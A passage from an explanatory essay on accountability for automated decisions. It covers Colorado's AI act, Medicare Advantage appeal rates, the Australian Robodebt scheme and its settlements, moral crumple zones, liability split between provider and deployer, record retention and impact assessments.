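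Colorado's right covers more decisions, because it applies whenever a tool materially influenced an unfavourable result. Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, the person can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data and for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the tool's output and not simply accept that output by default. The right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so the applicant could have her missing job added but could not demand a higher score.

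The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. Businesses understandably want some limit, since 20-minute reviews for all 2,000 rejected applicants would take about 667 hours. But if only 40 applicants asked, the reviews would take about 13 hours, and the employer would have difficulty arguing that this was unreasonable.

In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), who advise businesses, call the act a "lighter framework" than the 2024 law it replaced. The privacy group EPIC objected that deployers could use the draft rules to evade responsibility, and the same objection can be made to the cost limit on reviews. An employer whose tool makes more mistakes is likely to get more requests, and can then argue more plausibly that it can't afford to review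 them. A fairer test would compare the cost of one review with what the person requesting it stands to lose.

Enforcement may also be slow once the current pause ends. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must first notify the company and give it 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030.

### Few appeals do not mean few mistakes

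American health insurance has unusually good figures on how often people contest decisions. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, and its insurers often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

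That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. An insurer could point out that it reversed only 9% of its denials and conclude that the other 91% were right. But nobody had reconsidered most of them. The share of all denials that would fail on a second look is:

share = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u

Here u is the unknown share of unappealed denials that would be overturned on appeal. The result is 9% if u is 0, 27% if u is 20%, and 81% if unappealed denials would be overturned as often as appealed ones. The true figure is probably below 81%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

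A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The figures also do not separate decisions that involved AI from the rest, so they are better evidence about appeals in general than about AI.

The appeal rate ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Differences in accuracy alone probably do not explain this range, since the insurers also review different services and work with doctors in different ways.

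The organisation's appeal process can affect the reversal rate too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers' non-urgent requests in 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federally run insurance marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine appeals more carefully. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign that the appeal process works.

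Insurers have to publish these percentages but not the number of appeals behind them. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The invented employer should publish both numbers and have someone make a fresh decision on a random sample of uncontested rejections.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how little individual appeals achieve when an organisation keeps using a faulty method. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

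Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so this worked only for people with steady pay. In an article on Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford reports that, among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income throughout the year.

Deanna Amato, who later brought the decisive test case, worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. The following example has the same pattern, but uses invented figures and a simplified benefit rule. A student receives A$450 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above A$400.

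| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| July to December, 13 fortnights | She earned A$2,000 a fortnight and claimed nothing | She earned A$1,000 a fortnight |
| January to June, 13 fortnights | She earned nothing and correctly received A$450 | She earned A$1,000 a fortnight and should have received A$150 |
| Overpayment | None | 13 × A$300 = A$3,900 |

Her annual income of A$26,000 is correct in both columns. The software creates a false debt by assigning half of that income to months when she had no job.

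### Fewer checks and a reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, government staff seldom averaged incomes, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. Staff investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed much of that investigation and made averaging the default. Staff still had to check debt notices, but their targets rewarded quantity.

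The recipient now had to explain the discrepancy. If she did not provide enough evidence, the department treated the average as her real income and demanded the money. Some reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from a casual job they had left more than five years earlier. The government normally had to establish that a person owed it money before recovering a debt, but under Robodebt it could demand repayment because a payslip was missing.

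In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes how the government collected Robodebt payments by deducting instalments from people's later benefits, taking their tax refunds and recovering money from their bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

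The government therefore got money from 88% of the people it pursued for debts that had no proper legal basis, so payment was not a reliable sign that a debt was valid. Justice Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the 2026 settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

### Warnings and rulings that changed nothing

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

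After public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017. Officials misleadingly presented the 2014 advice as though it concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with legal requirements. Although the Ombudsman was independent, its review depended on the departments' account of their own legal advice.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could remake government decisions, sometimes won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes tribunal member Terry Carney's 2017 rulings against averaging. The Department of Human Services accepted these rulings in the individual cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions were public, so the reasoning stayed out of public view.

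In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government conceded Amato's case that November. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared debts invalid where officials had relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person probably earned a constant income. After the ruling, officials could still match tax and benefit records and use a discrepancy as a reason to investigate.

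### What would have exposed the fault

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's finding that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said departments that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review and make their business rules available to independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions, publication of important first-tier tribunal rulings, and a general rule against collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The table applies these and other ideas to the student with the false debt.

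| Safeguard | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|
| A notice that the department uses automated data matching | No. It would not mention averaging. |
| A letter giving her annual income and the debt | Probably not. The annual figure is correct. |
| A letter listing assumed and reported income for each fortnight | Yes. She would see A$1,000 in fortnights when she had no job. |
| A reviewer who repeats the calculation | No. The result would again be A$3,900. |
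| A reviewer who obtains her pay records | Yes, in her case. Others benefit only if the reviewer reports the cause. |
| An unpublished tribunal ruling | It would cancel her debt, but other recipients would not hear of it. |
| Published calculation rules | Yes. An outside expert could see the flaw without having a debt. |
| A rule that legal advice must accompany the proposal to ministers | Yes, before anyone received a debt. |

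Even a careful reviewer with full authority will not find the error by repeating the calculation, because the arithmetic was correct. The reviewer has to question the assumption behind it. Published rules also help only if someone acts on them. Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017, when he could hardly believe that the department was doing it, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

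### Settlements and findings up to 2026

The first class action settlement, in June 2021, was worth A$112 million, on top of the refunds the government had already promised. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021), in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*, note that the settlement covered about 648,000 people and paid nothing to almost a third of them. Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and thought incompetence more likely than conspiracy.

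The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence. It drew on more than 958,000 government documents and 115 witnesses, according to its own account, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The claimants used the new evidence to reopen the settlement and add a claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payments. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. After deducting the litigation funder's A$35 million, the compensation would average about A$3,500 per claimant if all qualify.

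Settling the responsibility of individuals took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. *Inspector’s Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission’s decision not to investigate referrals* (Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2024) examined that decision, focusing on what the head of the commission did after declaring a conflict of interest. An investigation began in April 2025.

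In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

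The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports his response that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. Three months later Justice Beach called the scheme an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility". The two conclusions are compatible because the commission was deciding whether individuals had acted corruptly, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

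### The moral crumple zone

Inquiries into automated systems often stop at the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

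One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. They misread the situation, but somebody else had designed a panel that made the mistake easy.

The invented employer could treat its reviewers the same way. Its June log records a reviewer's name for each of the 1,500 unread rejections, but not who decided to give two people 2,000 files a month or to buy the tool without measuring its errors. An investigator with only the log would probably blame the reviewers.

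The alternative is to start with the people who chose, funded and configured the system, since they could have prevented many errors at once. In June, that means asking who set the workload, who approved the tool and who decided what score leads to a rejection. A reviewer who had enough time, information and freedom to disagree but didn't read the file shares the blame, but one who told a manager in May that the files were piling up is much less responsible.

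Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody accepts it. In Robodebt, two departments, their lawyers and several ministers each had a part, and each could blame another. An organisation can reduce this risk by naming one senior person who approves the system before launch, receives the test results and has the power to stop it.

### Dividing liability between provider and deployer

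The tool that missed the second page came from another company, which may have known about the fault. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that provides a system and the company that deploys it, but a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it can take on the provider's duties as well.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, courts allocate fault for unlawful discrimination between a tool's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. An employer that buys a tool for scheduling interviews and uses it to rank applicants therefore can't shift liability to the developer.

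Suppose a court awards $100,000 to an applicant whom the tool rejected because of a disability. The court finds the developer 60% at fault for failing to disclose a known weakness, and the employer 40% at fault because nobody read the file. The developer's share is $60,000 and the employer's $40,000.

Many software contracts would undo that division by requiring the customer to cover all the supplier's losses. The act voids any such indemnity that protects a company from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. A developer that met its documentation duties can still have an indemnity for uses it did not intend, and both companies can buy insurance. Marmor and colleagues advise businesses to review their AI contracts immediately.

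The act does not itself make each company liable for the whole award. If the developer went bankrupt, the applicant might collect only $40,000, unless existing law lets her claim the rest from the employer. Under the GDPR, by contrast, when several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares. She does not have to work out which company caused which part of the error.

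### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

A court can divide fault only if it can find out what each party did. For the applicant with the missing job, an outsider would need these records:

| Record | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|
| Her data as the tool received it, and where it came from | Whether the second page was missing from the start |
| The tool's version, settings and cut-off on that date | Whether the same CV would produce the same result again |
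| The output and reasons on the reviewer's screen | What the reviewer could have noticed |
| The pages opened, the time spent, the first and final decisions and the reason | Whether a person made a judgement |
| The notice, the explanation and all correspondence | What she knew and when she could have objected |
| Complaints, corrections and searches for similar cases | Whether the employer already knew of the fault |
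| Test results, legal advice and approvals, with names | Who accepted the risk |

The periods for which organisations must keep such records vary widely:

| Law | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, deployers | Logs under their control | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, providers | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Colorado, deployers | Records needed to show compliance, such as tool versions and changes | At least 3 years after the decision |
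| Colorado, developers | Records needed to show compliance | At least 3 years after they create the record |
| US Regulation B, consumer lenders | Applications and the information used to assess them | 25 months after notifying the applicant |
| GDPR | Personal data | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary |

Six months is a short time to keep logs. If the employer deleted its June logs in December, an applicant who discovered in January that nobody had read her file could no longer prove it. Keeping everything forever would breach the GDPR and expose applicants to leaks. The employer can base the retention period on how long people have to bring a claim, restrict access to older files, and suspend deletion when someone complains.

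Records are also of little use if outsiders can't obtain them. The Royal Commission wanted Australia to stop keeping documents secret merely because they had gone to Cabinet. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) quotes a critic who says senior officials still ignore or mishandle freedom of information requests.

### Assessing the impact before launch

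An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Organisations write one before launch, while they can still change or abandon the plan, and update it when the system or its use changes. Investigators can later use it to see which risks managers knew about.

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. This applies even if a person makes the final decision, so an employer could not avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead.

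From December 2027 the AI Act will also require some deployers, including public bodies and organisations that score people's creditworthiness, to assess how the AI systems they use affect fundamental rights. The assessment must cover human oversight and complaint arrangements. This duty does not apply to most private employers, and Colorado dropped its own requirement for annual assessments in 2026.

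An assessment can become paperwork that nobody reads, so it should include a test that the system could fail. Before launching Robodebt, the department could have obtained payslips for 200 Newstart recipients with earnings and compared their actual fortnightly income with the average. On Whiteford's figures, about 190 of them would not have had a stable income.
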